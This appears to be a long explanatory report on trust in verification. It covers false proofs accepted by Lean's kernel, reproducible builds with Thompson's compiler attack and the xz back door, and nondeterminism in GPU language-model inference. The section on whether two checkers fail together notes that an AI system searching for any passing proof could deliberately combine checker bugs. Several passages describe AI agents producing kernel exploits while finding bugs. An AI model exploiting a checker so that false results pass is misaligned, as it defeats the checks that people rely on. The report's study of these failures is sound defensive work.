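The same property made the bug easy to isolate. When a program fails at random, an engineer who removes part of the input and sees the failure disappear can't tell whether the removal made the difference. With a deterministic kernel, one can delete part of a false proof, run the kernel again, and keep the deletion if the proof still passes. On 28 July, Kiran Gopinathan published a short proof of `False`, Lean's name for a statement with no proof, that used the same bug and had nothing to do with the Collatz conjecture. The developers proposed a fix an hour after his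 report and released a corrected version that day. (Brossard's advisory of 2 August states that no stable release contained the fix, but the release notes for version 4.32.2 contradict this.)

The Lean Kernel Arena's tests include a 59.2 KB file based on Gopinathan's proof, so anyone can now see the verdict change between kernel versions. Lean FRO's *Test "nested-unused-param"* shows that version 4.28.0 of the official kernel accepts the file in 39 milliseconds, while the corrected version rejects it in 31. Both versions check the same file, so the difference must come from the kernel.

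People who had accepted other proofs with the faulty kernel could also recheck those. Brossard recommends this for security-critical software, where a formal proof may be part of the evidence a regulator relies on. Rechecking takes little work if someone has kept the proof terms.

### Other false proofs in 2026

The Collatz bug was one of several. On 22 July, Lean's developers had fixed a kernel bug that Patrick Hulin found with the help of GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model. Lean FRO's *Lean 4.32.1* (2026) rates it less serious, because exploiting it required a malicious program running in the same process as the kernel, and such a program already had cruder ways to cheat. The bug did not affect comparator. Lean FRO's *Lean 4.33.0* (2026), from 10 August, lists a dozen kernel fixes and precautions, including the Collatz fix and one other fix for a soundness bug that affected comparator users.

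Daniel Selsam of OpenAI then reported a bug that arose because the kernel's version of equality is not transitive. Non-transitivity alone is safe, since at worst it makes the kernel reject a valid proof. But to save time, the kernel recorded successful comparisons and treated all terms linked through them as equal. It could therefore reject A = C if it checked that first, but accept it after confirming A = B and B = C. Lean FRO's *Lean 4.33.1* (2026), from 21 August, credits the discovery to OpenAI's internal models and reports that an OpenAI agent produced two separate exploits.

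An exploit of this kind targets the recursor, the induction principle that the kernel generates for each inductive type. `Nat.rec` in the student's proof is the recursor for the natural numbers. The kernel generates the recursor's type and its computation rules in separate passes. In Lean FRO's *Test "rec-missing-ih"*, a comparison succeeds in one pass and fails in the other, so the type requires an induction hypothesis that the computation rule leaves out. This mismatch leads to a proof of `False`.

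Replaying the stored proof did not reveal the problem, because the affected kernels regenerated the same broken recursor. Four official versions did this, including one released 11 days before the fix. Nanoda constructs recursors with its own code and caught both of OpenAI's exploits. Two other checkers in the arena, rpylean and nyaya, accept the false proof.

In September, Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) described a false proof that did not involve a kernel bug. The security company found it while using GPT-5.6 to review code. Lean has a function that extracts part of a string. For a one-byte request at an enormously distant position, the function's logical definition gave the empty string, but the compiled code returned the whole original string. Trail of Bits used ordinary evaluation to get one answer and native evaluation to get the other,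 proved that an empty string equals a non-empty one, and derived Fermat's Last Theorem from that. The editor showed the usual blue check marks, but the list of axioms showed that the proof used native evaluation.

Lean is not unusual in having such bugs. Lawrence Paulson, who created Isabelle, writes in the Machine Logic post *Why is it all in the kernel?* that people have found soundness bugs in Isabelle and many other proof assistants. Rocq's developers keep a public list of its critical bugs. In 2026, people with AI tools seem to have become faster at finding such bugs and turning them into proofs. Brossard reports that Leonardo de Moura, who created Lean, expects this to continue.

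### Whether two checkers fail together

The usual response to doubts about one proof checker is to run a second. Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* gives the standard reason, that a bug in one version of Lean's kernel is unlikely to be present in another. Lean FRO (2026) argued in a June presentation that disagreements between kernels reveal bugs that neither would catch alone. That is true, but comparing kernels reveals a bug only when they disagree.

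In a 1986 paper, *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multiversion Programming*, John Knight and Nancy Leveson tested whether separately written programs fail independently. Students at two American universities, working separately, wrote 27 versions of a program from the same specification. The program used simulated radar data to decide whether to launch an interceptor at a missile. Knight and Leveson ran all 27 versions on a million random inputs and compared the answers with those of a reference program.

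Six versions never failed, and each of the others was right on more than 99% of the inputs. But on 1,255 inputs at least two versions failed together, roughly ten times as many as expected if the failures were independent. On two inputs, eight versions failed. Some students had made the same mistake, while others had made different mistakes that affected the same inputs because those inputs were harder to handle correctly.

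When several safeguards fail for the same reason, engineers call it a common-cause failure. The effect on a pair of proof checkers can be large. If two checkers each miss 1 in 1,000 bad proofs, each misses 1,000 out of a million. If their failures are independent, the second checker misses only 1 in 1,000 of the proofs the first one missed, so just one bad proof in the million gets past both.

Now suppose that 10,000 of the million use some obscure feature of the logic, and that each checker misses a tenth of these and catches everything else. Each still misses 1,000 proofs, or 1 in 1,000, so measuring the checkers separately would give the same figures as before. But 100 proofs, a tenth of a tenth of the 10,000, are now missed by both. That is a hundred times as many as in the independent case, even though neither checker was copied from the other. If the second checker were a translation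 of the first, bugs included, both would miss the same 1,000.

Lean has examples of both kinds of dependence. Lean4lean had the Collatz bug because its author had translated the official kernel's code for inductive types. One of the bugs fixed on 21 August was in both the official kernel and nanoda. Lean treats any two proofs of the same proposition as equal, so it must not let anyone extract data from a proof. Otherwise one could take "true" from one proof and "false" from another, and conclude that true equals false. To enforce this rule, a kernel has to recognise when a type is a proposition. When the official kernel could not determine this, it treated the type as not being a proposition instead of reporting an error. The developers found that nanoda also accepted the resulting proof of `False`, though they believe that lean4lean did not have this bug. The arena keeps a related case,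 Lean FRO's *Test "proj-of-subst-prop"*, which version 4.28.0 of the official kernel and a variant called still-nanoda both accept. The current versions of the official kernel and nanoda reject it.

Checkers can also share the software underneath them. Until August, some official releases of Lean used an old version of GMP, a widely used library for arithmetic on very large numbers. Bugs in that version could make Lean's results wrong in rare cases. Another bug, in the memory management of programs compiled with Lean, could corrupt the official kernel's memory on machines with at least 18 GB of free RAM. That bug did not affect Nanoda because Nanoda is written in Rust.

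The Collatz proof is different because the two bugs were unrelated. A random bad proof would be very unlikely to trigger both in the right way, but an attacker, or an AI system searching for any proof that passes, can combine them deliberately. Failure rates measured on ordinary mistakes are therefore a poor guide to this risk. A second checker still makes the attack harder, because both programs must have a usable bug at the same time. The version of nanoda that was current when the Collatz proof appeared would have rejected it.

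Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic’s Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) mentions two newer checkers, con-leche and con-ron, that come with formal proofs that they cannot accept an incorrect proof. These proofs leave less to luck, but someone still has to check them with some program, and the programs have to run on working hardware. By Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, a consistent system as strong as Lean's also cannot prove its own consistency, so a proof that rules out a contradiction in Lean's logic has to assume something beyond that logic.

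### Lam's problem

Mathematicians faced a similar question in 1989, when a result depended on a long computer search that left no proof to check. The search concerned projective planes, arrangements of points and lines in which any two points lie on exactly one line and any two lines meet in exactly one point. A plane of order n has n² + n + 1 points and the same number of lines, with n + 1 points on each line. The smallest, of order 2, has seven points and seven lines. A plane of order 10 would have 111 points and 111 lines, with 11 points on each line, and nobody knew whether one existed.

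There are far too many possible arrangements to try them all. But earlier work, some of it also by computer, had shown that a plane of order 10 would have to contain exactly 24,675 sets of 19 points where every line of the plane passes through an odd number of the points in each set. Clement Lam, Larry Thiel and Stanley Swiercz used programs to go through the possible arrangements of such a set and try to extend each one to a complete plane. Much of the work ran on a CRAY-1A supercomputer. They found no arrangement that could be completed and concluded that there is no plane of order 10.

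Lam and his colleagues described this as an experimental result, and warned against treating it as a proof in the traditional sense. In a 1991 article on the search, Lam was particularly worried about undetected hardware errors. If a bit in the computer's memory flipped at random, the program could skip a branch of the search without any sign of an error. The CRAY reportedly had about one such error per thousand hours, so he expected two or three in the whole search. The team found one by chance. After a hardware fault, a colleague re-ran the cases that the machine had processed just before it, and the statistics for one of them had changed.

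Lam had a good argument that random hardware errors did not matter. If a plane existed, the search could have found it from any of its 24,675 special sets, and a few random errors would almost certainly not have made it fail on all of them. This argument assumes that the errors are independent, which is reasonable for random bit flips but not for a mistake in the program, which could make the search miss the plane from every set. Re-running the program would catch most random hardware errors but would repeat any programming mistake.

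In 2011, a second search with separately written code also found no plane. That was better evidence than another run of the 1989 programs, for the same reason that an independent checker is better than a replay. But it was another specialised program, and its only output was that it had found nothing, which could also be the output of a search that accidentally skipped a case.

Curtis Bright and colleagues approached the problem differently in *A SAT-based Resolution of Lam's Problem*, published in 2021. They translated the search into formulas built from true-or-false variables, and used SAT solvers, programs that look for values that make a formula true. When there are none, a solver can write a certificate that shows why. A small example has two variables, a and b, and four conditions:

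- a or b
- a or not b
- not a or b
- not a or not b

A certificate for this example needs only two lines. The first is "a". The checker tests it by assuming that a is false. The first condition then requires b to be true and the second requires it to be false, which is impossible, so a must be true. The second line is a contradiction, which follows because, when a is true, the third condition requires b to be true and the fourth requires it to be false. The checker tests each line by following forced consequences, so it doesn't need any information about how the solver found them. Real certificates may have many millions of lines, but the checking works in much the same way.

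If a bug or a hardware error made the solver write a line that didn't follow, the check would normally fail at that line. If the solver skipped a case, that case would be missing from the certificate. A certificate lets others check the reason for the answer, whereas repeating the search could only produce another "nothing found". A Lean proof term is also a certificate in this sense, although the Collatz case shows that the program checking it can be wrong.

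Bright and colleagues confirmed that no plane of order 10 exists, but they also found inconsistencies in both earlier searches, which had agreed on the final answer even though neither was entirely reliable. The new certificates show only that the formulas have no solution. The argument that a plane of order 10 would give a solution relies on theorems that nobody had yet proved formally, and on a correct translation of the problem into formulas.

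### Whether the formal statement is the intended one

A proof can pass every checker, with no bugs anywhere, and still not prove what its author claims. In the Collatz problem this is very easy to arrange by accident:

```
def step (n : Nat) : Nat :=
  if n % 2 = 0 then n / 2 else 3 * n + 1

theorem collatz_false : ∃ n : Nat, ∀ k : Nat, step^[k] n ≠ 1
```

The definition describes the procedure correctly, and `step^[k] n` is the result of applying it k times to n. So the theorem states that some natural number never reaches 1, which looks like a disproof of the conjecture. But Lean's natural numbers include 0. Half of 0 is 0, so 0 never reaches 1, and the theorem is true and easy to prove. The conjecture is about positive numbers, so the statement should have included the condition `n > 0`. Every kernel would be right to accept a proof of the version above, so running more independent checkers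 would not reveal the mistake. noze's *Ten mathematical results with a Lean certificate*, a company's blog post about another set of formal proofs, calls the result of such a mistake a theorem that is "true and off target".

The Riemann Hypothesis shows how people can guard against this. The Riemann zeta function is zero at every negative even integer, and the hypothesis is that all its other zeros have real part 1/2. On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, released a Lean proof of it that he had found with the company's model Claude. The proof is about 17 million lines long, so nobody was going to read it through. But Mathlib already contained a definition called `RiemannHypothesis`, and the Lean and Mathlib communities confirmed that Alpöge's theorem used exactly that definition, as unwire.hk's *黎曼猜想證明獲 Lean 社群正式認證 Claude 協助破解 167 年數學難題* (2026) reports.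 Because the theorem used the existing definition, neither Alpöge nor Claude could make the problem easier by changing the statement.

The communities announced on 21 November that they had full confidence in the statement and the proof. Nanoda and con-leche had accepted the complete export, and the main theorems relied only on Lean's three standard axioms. The official kernel had replayed all 175,187 modules, but its check of the complete export was still running on 22 November, according to *Гипотеза Римана* (2026), a Russian news report. A repeat of the Collatz episode seems very unlikely because several current checkers agree, including one with its own soundness proof.

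Business Standard's *Riemann puzzle* points out that there was still no conventional explanation of the argument that mathematicians could read. Alpöge himself described the code as full of garbage and suggested that much of it might be unnecessary. The Clay Mathematics Institute, which offers a million dollars for a solution, requires publication, at least two years of scrutiny and general acceptance by mathematicians. On 22 November its website still listed the problem as unsolved.

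## Programs that compile to identical bits

Most people who use Lean's kernel download it as a binary, a file of processor instructions that nobody can realistically read. The developers wrote source code, which people can read, and a program called a compiler translated it into the binary. Someone who has studied every line of the source still has to trust that the binary came from it. Whoever controls the compiling machine could add a back door, a hidden way in, that isn't in the source. The same is true of most other software, including web browsers and phone apps.

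One way to find out is to compile the source again and compare the files. A build is the process of turning source code into something people can install, including packaging the files. The comparison works only if two untampered builds produce the same file, and often they don't. The Reproducible Builds project, which grew out of the Linux distribution Debian, helps programmers remove the differences. According to Reproducible Builds' *Definitions*, a build is reproducible if anyone with the same source code, build environment and build instructions can recreate bitwise identical copies of the specified files.

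The environment usually includes compiler and library versions, and settings such as the language. The software's authors or distributors decide which of these details matter, and the project advises them to keep the list short. The program or package has to match exactly, but by-products such as build logs normally don't.

### How rebuilders compare files

Rebuilders compare files by their hashes. A hash function turns a file of any size into a short string, and changing a single bit of the file gives a completely different string. Two people can therefore each build a program and compare the 64-character hashes instead of sending each other the files.

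When Debian's machines build a package, they record the build environment in a small file. Volunteers run a program called rebuilderd, which uses this file to recreate the environment, builds the package again and compares the result with the one Debian distributes. In his talk *reproduce.debian.net*, Levsen (2026) counted five or six rebuilderd installations for Debian and asked Debian developers for more, so that users would not have to rely on him alone.

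With several independent rebuilders, a user can wait until they agree before installing anything, and an attacker then has to compromise all of them. Few users can do this yet, because most package managers can't check for this agreement. In June 2026, Reproducible Builds (2026) described a demonstration of a Debian system that installs a package only if it and everything it depends on are reproducible.

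The Reproducible Builds project requires files to be identical bit for bit, not just the same in every way that matters. Participants in an early discussion of the project agreed that a check should need no specialised comparison program. Such a program would have to ignore harmless differences, and an attacker could try to hide something among them. GNU's *Reproducible Builds* warns that even when the only difference is a date or a user name, confirming this can take considerable work.

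### Why two honest builds differ

Here is a complete program in the language C:

```
#include <stdio.h>
int main(void) {
  printf("Compiled on %s\n", __DATE__);
}
```

The compiler replaces `__DATE__` with the current date. Suppose a developer compiles the program on 11 May 2026 and a rebuilder compiles it on 12 May, with the same compiler and settings. The developer's binary contains the text `May 11 2026` and the rebuilder's contains `May 12 2026`. A computer stores the character 1 as 00110001 and the character 2 as 00110010, so the two files differ in one byte. (Many build tools also add an ID computed from the file's contents, and that would differ too.)

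The hashes look unrelated, so the rebuilder can't tell from them whether the cause is a date or a back door. A tool called diffoscope unpacks both files and shows where they differ. To remove the difference, both people can set a variable called `SOURCE_DATE_EPOCH` to the time of the last change to the source, in seconds since the start of 1970. If that was 00:00 UTC on 4 May 2026, the value is 1777852800, and a compiler that supports the variable writes `May  4 2026` in both binaries. The message "Compiled on May 4" is then false, so it would be better to leave the date out of the program.

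Levsen's list of common causes has timestamps at the top, followed by build paths and then "all the rest". The usual causes have fairly simple remedies:

- **Time zones.** Even with a fixed timestamp, a machine in Berlin and one in Tokyo may write it as different local times. The build should use one fixed time zone.
- **File order.** A build that packs every file in a folder may take them in whatever order the disk returns them. The remedy is to sort them by name. A tool called disorderfs deliberately shuffles the order to expose builds that depend on it.
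- **Build paths.** Compilers often record the folder they worked in, to help with debugging, and `/home/anna` and `/home/ben` give different binaries. Rebuilders can use the same folder, or tell the compiler to leave it out.
- **Parallelism.** If a machine compiles ten files at once and joins the results as they finish, the order depends on timing. The build tool should wait and join them in a fixed order. Some builds also copy the number of available processor cores into their output, and their authors have to stop them doing so.
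- **Randomness.** Some build tools give each build a random ID. They can compute one from the contents instead, or start the random-number generator from a fixed seed.

Some causes of differing output are harder to spot. In *Countering Trusting Trust through Diverse Double-Compiling*, Wheeler (2010) mentions a report that the output of some versions of a Java compiler depended on where the compiler had stored its data in memory.

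### How much software builds reproducibly

In May 2026, Levsen reported that rebuilders had reproduced 97.2% of the packages for ordinary PCs in forky, Debian's next release. For three other common processor types, the figures were between 97.0% and 97.7%. The project also runs a stress test that varies the conditions between two builds. Reproducible Builds found that in June, 95.4% of forky's packages for PCs passed this test, 3.3% built differently each time, and most of the rest failed to build.

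Debian also changed its rules in May 2026, when Gevers (2026) announced in *bits from the release team* that Debian "must ship reproducible packages". New packages that rebuilders can't reproduce no longer enter testing, the collection that becomes the next release. The rule also blocks new versions of packages that used to be reproducible and no longer are. Developers can ask for exceptions, and older packages that were never reproducible may stay for now. In a follow-up message, Gevers defended using the easier test, which recreates Debian's own build conditions, because users need to know whether someone can reproduce the binaries they run.

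Debian is strict about what it accepts, so its success might not carry over to larger collections. *Does Functional Package Management Enable Reproducible Builds at Scale?* (Malka, Zacchiroli and Zimmermann, 2025) tested this on nixpkgs, a collection of about 100,000 packages. Its package manager, Nix, builds each package in a sandbox that contains only the inputs listed in its recipe. The researchers took 17 snapshots of the collection from July 2017 to April 2023, about four months apart. During 2024, they rebuilt every package in these snapshots, 709,816 builds in all, and compared the results with the binaries the project's servers had made years earlier.

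More than 99% of the packages still built. The share that was bitwise identical rose from 69% to 91%, apart from a sharp drop in June 2020, when only 6% of Python packages matched. The cause was a change in how pip, Python's installation tool, compiled files. Python packages had recovered to 98% by April 2023, while Haskell packages stayed at around 60% for most of the period.

The researchers looked for embedded dates by searching for "2024" in the lines that appeared only in the rebuilt files, because all of the rebuilds and none of the original builds took place that year. They found build dates in 14.8% of the packages that differed. Copied environment variables and build IDs each accounted for 2.2%, and details of the machine's operating system for 1.3%. Together, these four causes explained less than a fifth of the packages that differed, so most of the causes remain unidentified.

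The researchers also examined 100 changes that had made a package reproducible. They found no mention of reproducibility in 93 of them, and 76 were routine updates. The 91% figure may slightly overstate the collection's reproducibility, because each rebuild used stored copies of the other packages it needed. In a full rebuild from scratch, a difference in one package could spread to those that depend on it.

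Match rates are lower in other collections. Reproducible Builds (2026) summarises a study by Denise Nanni and colleagues of F-Droid, a catalogue of open-source Android apps. They tried to rebuild 18,904 app versions that F-Droid had already confirmed as reproducible. 83% still built, and 94% of those were identical. Most of the failed builds were missing a dependency that had disappeared. Jens Dietrich and colleagues studied 12,180 popular releases on PyPI, the main public index of Python packages. Two automatic rebuilding tools produced identical files for only 15.4% and 19.1% of their rebuilds. Nearly all the Python packages in nixpkgs matched, so the low PyPI rates probably have more to do with how developers build and record their releases than with Python itself.

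Dietrich and colleagues suggest accepting some rebuilds that aren't identical. Their tool applies fixed rules to remove differences known to be harmless, then compares what is left. When rebuilds started from equivalent source code, it established a match for 60.2% with one rebuilding tool and 78.9% with the other. Both rates are far better than 15%, but users have to trust the rules. Malka and colleagues doubt that such compromises are necessary, since nixpkgs reaches 91% without them.

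### Thompson's compiler attack

A matching hash doesn't show that software is safe. Levsen points out that insecure software is still insecure if its build is reproducible. An attacker can also leave the source code clean and hide malicious code in the compiler. Ken Thompson, one of the creators of the Unix operating system, explained how in his Turing Award lecture, *Reflections on Trusting Trust* (1984).

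Thompson's attack depends on the common practice of writing a compiler in the language it compiles. He started with a harmless example, making a C compiler accept `\v` for a vertical tab, just as it accepts `\n` for a new line. He put the vertical tab's character code, 11, in the compiler's source, compiled it and installed the new binary. This binary could translate `\v`, so he could then replace the 11 in the source with `\v`. The number no longer appeared in the source, but each new compiler binary inherited it from the one before.

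Thompson used the same trick to plant a back door. He changed the compiler so that whenever it compiled Unix's login program, it added code to accept a password of his choice. He then added a second change, which made the compiler insert both changes whenever it compiled a compiler. After building and installing this version once, he removed the changes from the source. Anyone could then read the source of the compiler and the login program and find nothing wrong, but the corrupted binary would still corrupt every compiler and login program it compiled.

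Rebuilding the login program wouldn't help. If ten people build it with the same corrupted compiler, they all get the same back door and their hashes agree. The compiler is part of the environment that a reproducible build holds fixed, so this is a common-cause failure. According to Wheeler, Thompson used the attack on another group at Bell Labs, who never noticed, but the corrupted compiler never left the company.

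### Diverse double-compiling

David Wheeler's paper, first published in 2005, describes a way to detect the attack with a second compiler. He credits the idea to a short online post by Henry Spencer in 1998. Let A be the suspect compiler's binary, s the source code it supposedly came from, and T the binary of a different compiler for the same language. In the simplest case, A's makers used an earlier build of s to compile s, so that A should be able to reproduce itself. The method, diverse double-compiling, then goes as follows:

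1. Compile s with A and check that the result is identical to A. If it isn't, some input is uncontrolled, and the later comparison would fail too. A corrupted compiler can pass this test.
2. Compile s with T. Call the result X.
3. Compile s again, this time with X. Call the result Y.
4. Compare Y with A, bit by bit.

X and A will almost certainly have different bits, because T and A translate source code in different ways. But if A is honest, X and A are two translations of the same program and should behave the same. For example, two C compilers would turn a program that prints 2 + 2 into different binaries, but both binaries would print 4. Since X and A are compilers, behaving the same means producing the same binary from the same source. Given s, A produces A, so X should too, and Y should match A exactly.

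If A has a back door that isn't in s, T can't copy it into X, because steps 2 and 3 don't use any program that contains it. X therefore builds a clean Y, which differs from A.

The method assumes that T doesn't contain the same hidden code. T may have other back doors, as long as they don't affect how it compiles s. T must also interpret s as its authors intended, including any nonstandard language features they used. The compiler that s describes must be deterministic, and anything that affects its output, such as its settings, must be the same each time. The machine and the program that compares the files must also be trustworthy.

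An accidental mistake in this procedure will usually make Y differ from A, which raises a false alarm but doesn't hide an attack. For an attack to go unnoticed, someone must also have corrupted T so that it reproduces exactly the same change. Wheeler suggests using for T a compiler that is older than A and unrelated to it, since whoever wrote it could hardly have planned for a program that didn't exist yet. T can be slow or run on a different kind of processor, because it is used only once.

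Wheeler first tried the method on a small C compiler called tcc, with the widely used compiler GCC as T. His dissertation, *Fully Countering Trusting Trust through Diverse Double-Compiling* (2010), applies it to GCC and to a Lisp compiler that had been deliberately corrupted. The dissertation also formally proves that the method works if the assumptions hold, and extends the method to compilers built by an earlier version with different source code.

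A match shows only that A corresponds to s, so people still have to read s. They may also have to read older versions. An attacker could put self-copying code into version 2 of a compiler's source and remove it from version 3. If the makers built version 3 with version 2, version 3's binary would be corrupted even though its source was clean. Wheeler calls this a pop-up attack and recommends repeating the check for every release.

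### The xz back door

In March 2024, Andres Freund, a database developer, discovered a back door in xz, a compression program that most Linux systems include. According to *How NixOS and reproducible builds could have detected the xz backdoor* (Malka, 2025), someone using the name Jia Tan had become a maintainer of the project and worked towards the attack for about three years. The back door would have let the attacker run commands on affected machines that accepted remote logins through ssh.

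The compilers had not been tampered with. Jia Tan had hidden malicious code inside two compressed files that looked like test data, and the releases contained an altered build script that extracted the code and added it to the program. *Validating tarballs against git repositories* (2024), from the Debian mailing list, explains that building from the source archives for versions 5.6.0 and 5.6.1 produced the back door, while building from the public repository where developers track their changes did not. Distributions such as Debian built from the archives. A rebuilder who used the same archive would have got the same back door, and a matching hash would have shown only that Debian had compiled the archive faithfully.

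Malka argues that reproducible builds could still have revealed the attack. For example, someone could have built xz from both the archive and the repository and investigated why the binaries differed. In *Verified Reproducible Tarballs*, Josefsson (2025) recommends making the archives reproducible from the repository, so that reviewers can concentrate on the code there. Even finding the matching version can be difficult. Yan Li and colleagues studied 2,984 Python packages and found that version labels led to the right place in the repository for only about 85% of them. The July report from Reproducible Builds also summarises this study.

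On the Debian mailing list, Vincent Bernat doubted that any of this would have stopped Jia Tan, who also controlled the repository and could have put the missing part there. Another developer replied that more people build and test from the repository (*Re*, 2024). Bernat is right that comparing the archive with the repository can't catch malicious code that is in both.

A different defence is to restrict what a build may read. *Build Code is Still Code* (2026) presents Foreman, a tool that does this. The researchers set a rule that the step that compiles xz should not read the folder of test files. When they built the compromised version, Foreman warned about exactly the two files that contained the malicious code. The rule was simple and didn't mention the back door, although the researchers chose it after the attack was known.

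### Build checks and proof checks

A successful rebuild shows that a binary comes from a particular source, given the compiler, much as a successful proof check shows that a statement follows from particular axioms. In both cases, people still have to judge the input. The xz case is much like the mistaken Collatz theorem in the previous section, because the check works correctly on the wrong input. But reading a theorem and its definitions can be much less work than reading a program. A reviewer of xz would have had to suspect the build script and test files as well as the program itself.

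If two students submit different proofs that 0 + n = n, the kernel can accept both, because it tests each one against the rules and never compares them. Rebuilders have no such rules for judging a binary on its own, so they have to make another one and compare the two. They require identical bits because, as Wheeler's dissertation notes, no program can decide in general whether two different binaries behave the same. This is why OpenAI's agents could search for a proof at random without affecting the check, while one random ID in a build is enough to make the comparison fail.

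Rebuilding also takes about as much computing time as building the software the first time. The nixpkgs study took 14,296 hours of build time, a little over a minute per package. Checking a proof, by contrast, can take far less computing time than the search that found it.

A proof can sometimes replace a rebuild. CompCert is a compiler for a large part of C, and its developers used Rocq to prove that the code it generates behaves as the source code specifies. People who rely on that proof don't need a second build to catch a translation error, but they still need to know that their CompCert binary is the one its developers proved correct. Lean's kernel has the same problem. A compiler corrupted in Thompson's way could produce a kernel that accepts a false proof, and replaying the proof with that kernel would repeat the error. A second checker would help only if the corrupted compiler had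 no part in building it.

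## Why the same GPU computation can give different answers

Once a developer has removed the dates, random IDs and other stray inputs, a compiler turns the same source into the same bits every time. The output of a large language model is harder to reproduce. These models run on graphics processing units (GPUs), chips that do thousands of calculations at once, and nearly all of those calculations use rounded numbers. Because of this rounding, the order in which a computer adds numbers can change the total.

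Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, an article that Horace He wrote for the AI company in September 2025, gives a short example:

- (0.1 + 10²⁰) − 10²⁰ gives 0.
- 0.1 + (10²⁰ − 10²⁰) gives 0.1.

Computers store these numbers in floating point, which keeps a fixed number of significant digits and an exponent. The usual 64-bit format keeps about 16 digits, so near 10²⁰ the closest numbers it can represent are 16,384 apart. Adding 0.1 to 10²⁰ changes nothing, so the subtraction leaves 0. In the second line, the two large numbers cancel first, and the 0.1 remains. The same article gives an example of eight numbers whose exact total is zero. Adding them in 10,000 random orders produces 102 different totals, all of them tiny.

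Language models usually work with much shorter numbers, which makes the problem worse. In the common 16-bit format BF16, the next number after 1 is 1.0078125. *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death* (Yuan, Li and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of adding 0.0016, 0.0027 and 1. Adding the two small numbers first gives 0.0043, which is more than half the gap between 1 and the next number, so the total rounds up to 1.0078125. If the computer starts with 1 + 0.0016, the result rounds back to 1, and adding 0.0027 rounds to 1 again. In the 32-bit format FP32, both orders give the same answer.

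### From a rounding error to a different text

A language model writes one token at a time. It computes a score for every token in its vocabulary and converts the scores into probabilities. The software then picks the next token, and a setting called temperature controls how random that choice is. At temperature zero the software always picks the most probable token, so the same prompt should always produce the same text.

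Each score is the result of a long chain of sums, many with thousands of terms, and adding the terms in a different order changes the last digits. This rarely matters. If one token has a probability of 90% and the next has 5%, rounding error won't reverse their order. But Yuan and colleagues show two runs of one model on the same question that produced identical text up to a certain word. For that word, the first run gave "know" a probability of 49.75% and "have" 43.91%. The second gave "have" 46.65% and "know" 46.64%, so the software picked "have" instead.

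After that, the two runs can't be expected to match again, because the model computes each later token from all the text so far, which now differs between them. Models that reason at length before answering are especially likely to diverge, because they produce thousands of tokens and a near-tie between candidates for any one of them can make the runs differ.

### Thread order and batch size

Rounding can make two runs differ only if the order of addition changes between them. The usual explanation for this change is that a GPU divides a sum among many parallel threads and adds their parts in whatever order the threads finish. Yuan and colleagues give this explanation, and Thinking Machines Lab quotes their wording and disagrees with it.

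Some GPU routines add partial results in the order they arrive, so the answer can change from run to run. (Programmers call these routines kernels, but they are unrelated to the kernel of a proof assistant.) In *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures*, Cooper, Jeong and colleagues (2026) tested a matrix multiplication that works this way. On 15 of 18 combinations of matrix size and GPU, 50 runs gave 50 different results. But according to Thinking Machines Lab, a language model normally uses no such routine when it produces text. Programmers have found ways to keep the order of addition fixed with almost no loss of speed. Multiplying the same two matrices on a GPU 1,000 times usually gives bitwise identical results, even though many threads share the work.

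Thinking Machines Lab instead traces the variation to the number of requests a server handles together. To save time, servers collect requests into batches, and the size of the batch affects how the GPU divides up its sums. Suppose a simplified GPU has eight cores, and each request needs a sum of 1,000 numbers. If eight requests arrive together, each core can take one request and add its numbers from first to last. If only one request arrives, seven cores would otherwise be idle, so the software splits the sum into eight parts of 125 numbers and then adds the eight subtotals. This adds the same numbers in a different order, so rounding may produce a different total.

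A server of this kind is deterministic in the sense that the same batch always gives the same results. But a user supplies only one of the requests in the batch, so the same request can get different results at different times. Under the first of this report's three questions, the size of the batch counts as an input. It depends on how many other people are using the service at that moment, so the user can't control it and usually can't find it out. Switching from GPUs to other chips wouldn't help, because software for those also divides the work differently for different batch sizes.

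Both explanations start from the same fact about rounding. Yuan and colleagues deliberately changed the batch size and the hardware and found that the output changed, as we would expect if the division of work were the cause. Their experiments fit the second explanation at least as well as the first.

### A thousand requests about Richard Feynman

To measure the effect, Thinking Machines Lab sent the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" to Qwen3-235B, a large model from the Chinese company Alibaba, 1,000 times at temperature zero. Each answer was 1,000 tokens long. The model produced 80 different answers, and the most common one appeared only 78 times.

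All 1,000 answers were the same for the first 102 tokens, which included Feynman's date of birth. At the 103rd token, 992 continued with "Queens, New York" and eight with "New York City". Both are correct, since Queens is part of New York City. The answers split further at later tokens.

The company then replaced three kinds of GPU routine with batch-invariant versions, whose output for one request does not depend on which other requests the server processes with it. The routines were matrix multiplication, normalisation (which rescales a list of numbers) and attention (which combines information from earlier tokens). All three add up long lists, and the new versions always group the additions in the same way, however many requests there are. For attention over 1,000 earlier tokens, an ordinary routine might divide the list evenly among the free cores, for example into four parts of 250.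 The batch-invariant routine always divides it into three pieces of 256 and one of 232. With the new routines, all 1,000 answers about Feynman were identical.

This is slower because some cores are idle while others work. In a separate test on a much smaller model, one GPU took 26 seconds to produce 1,000 short answers with ordinary software and 55 seconds with the first batch-invariant version. After some tuning, the batch-invariant version took 42 seconds, about 62% longer than the ordinary software.

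Less than two weeks later, the developers of SGLang, a widely used program for running language models, built on this work. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) reports an average slowdown of 34.35% with the two faster attention routines it tested. The tests used different workloads, so this figure isn't directly comparable with the earlier one. In one check, 50 trials of the same prompt gave up to 18 different outputs in normal mode and one output in deterministic mode. The deterministic mode did not yet support mixture-of-experts models, which use only part of the network for each token, and it needed further changes before it could spread a model over more than two GPUs. The developers recommended it mainly for debugging and reproducing results.

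### Different hardware and shorter numbers

Even batch-invariant routines may give different answers on a different type of GPU. To test how much the whole set-up matters, Yuan and colleagues ran four small language models at temperature zero in 12 set-ups, which combined two types of GPU, two or four GPUs at a time, and batches of 8, 16 or 32 requests.

The largest effect was on a 7-billion-parameter reasoning model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, which answered the 30 problems of the AIME 2024 mathematics competition. In BF16, the standard deviation of its accuracy across the 12 set-ups was 9.15 percentage points. One problem is worth 3.33 points, so the score typically moved by nearly three problems for reasons unrelated to the model. On a set of 500 problems, the standard deviation was only about one point, because many of the changes cancelled out. The length of the answers to the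 AIME problems varied even more, with an average standard deviation of about 9,200 tokens, compared with about 120 and 210 tokens for the two models that don't reason at length.

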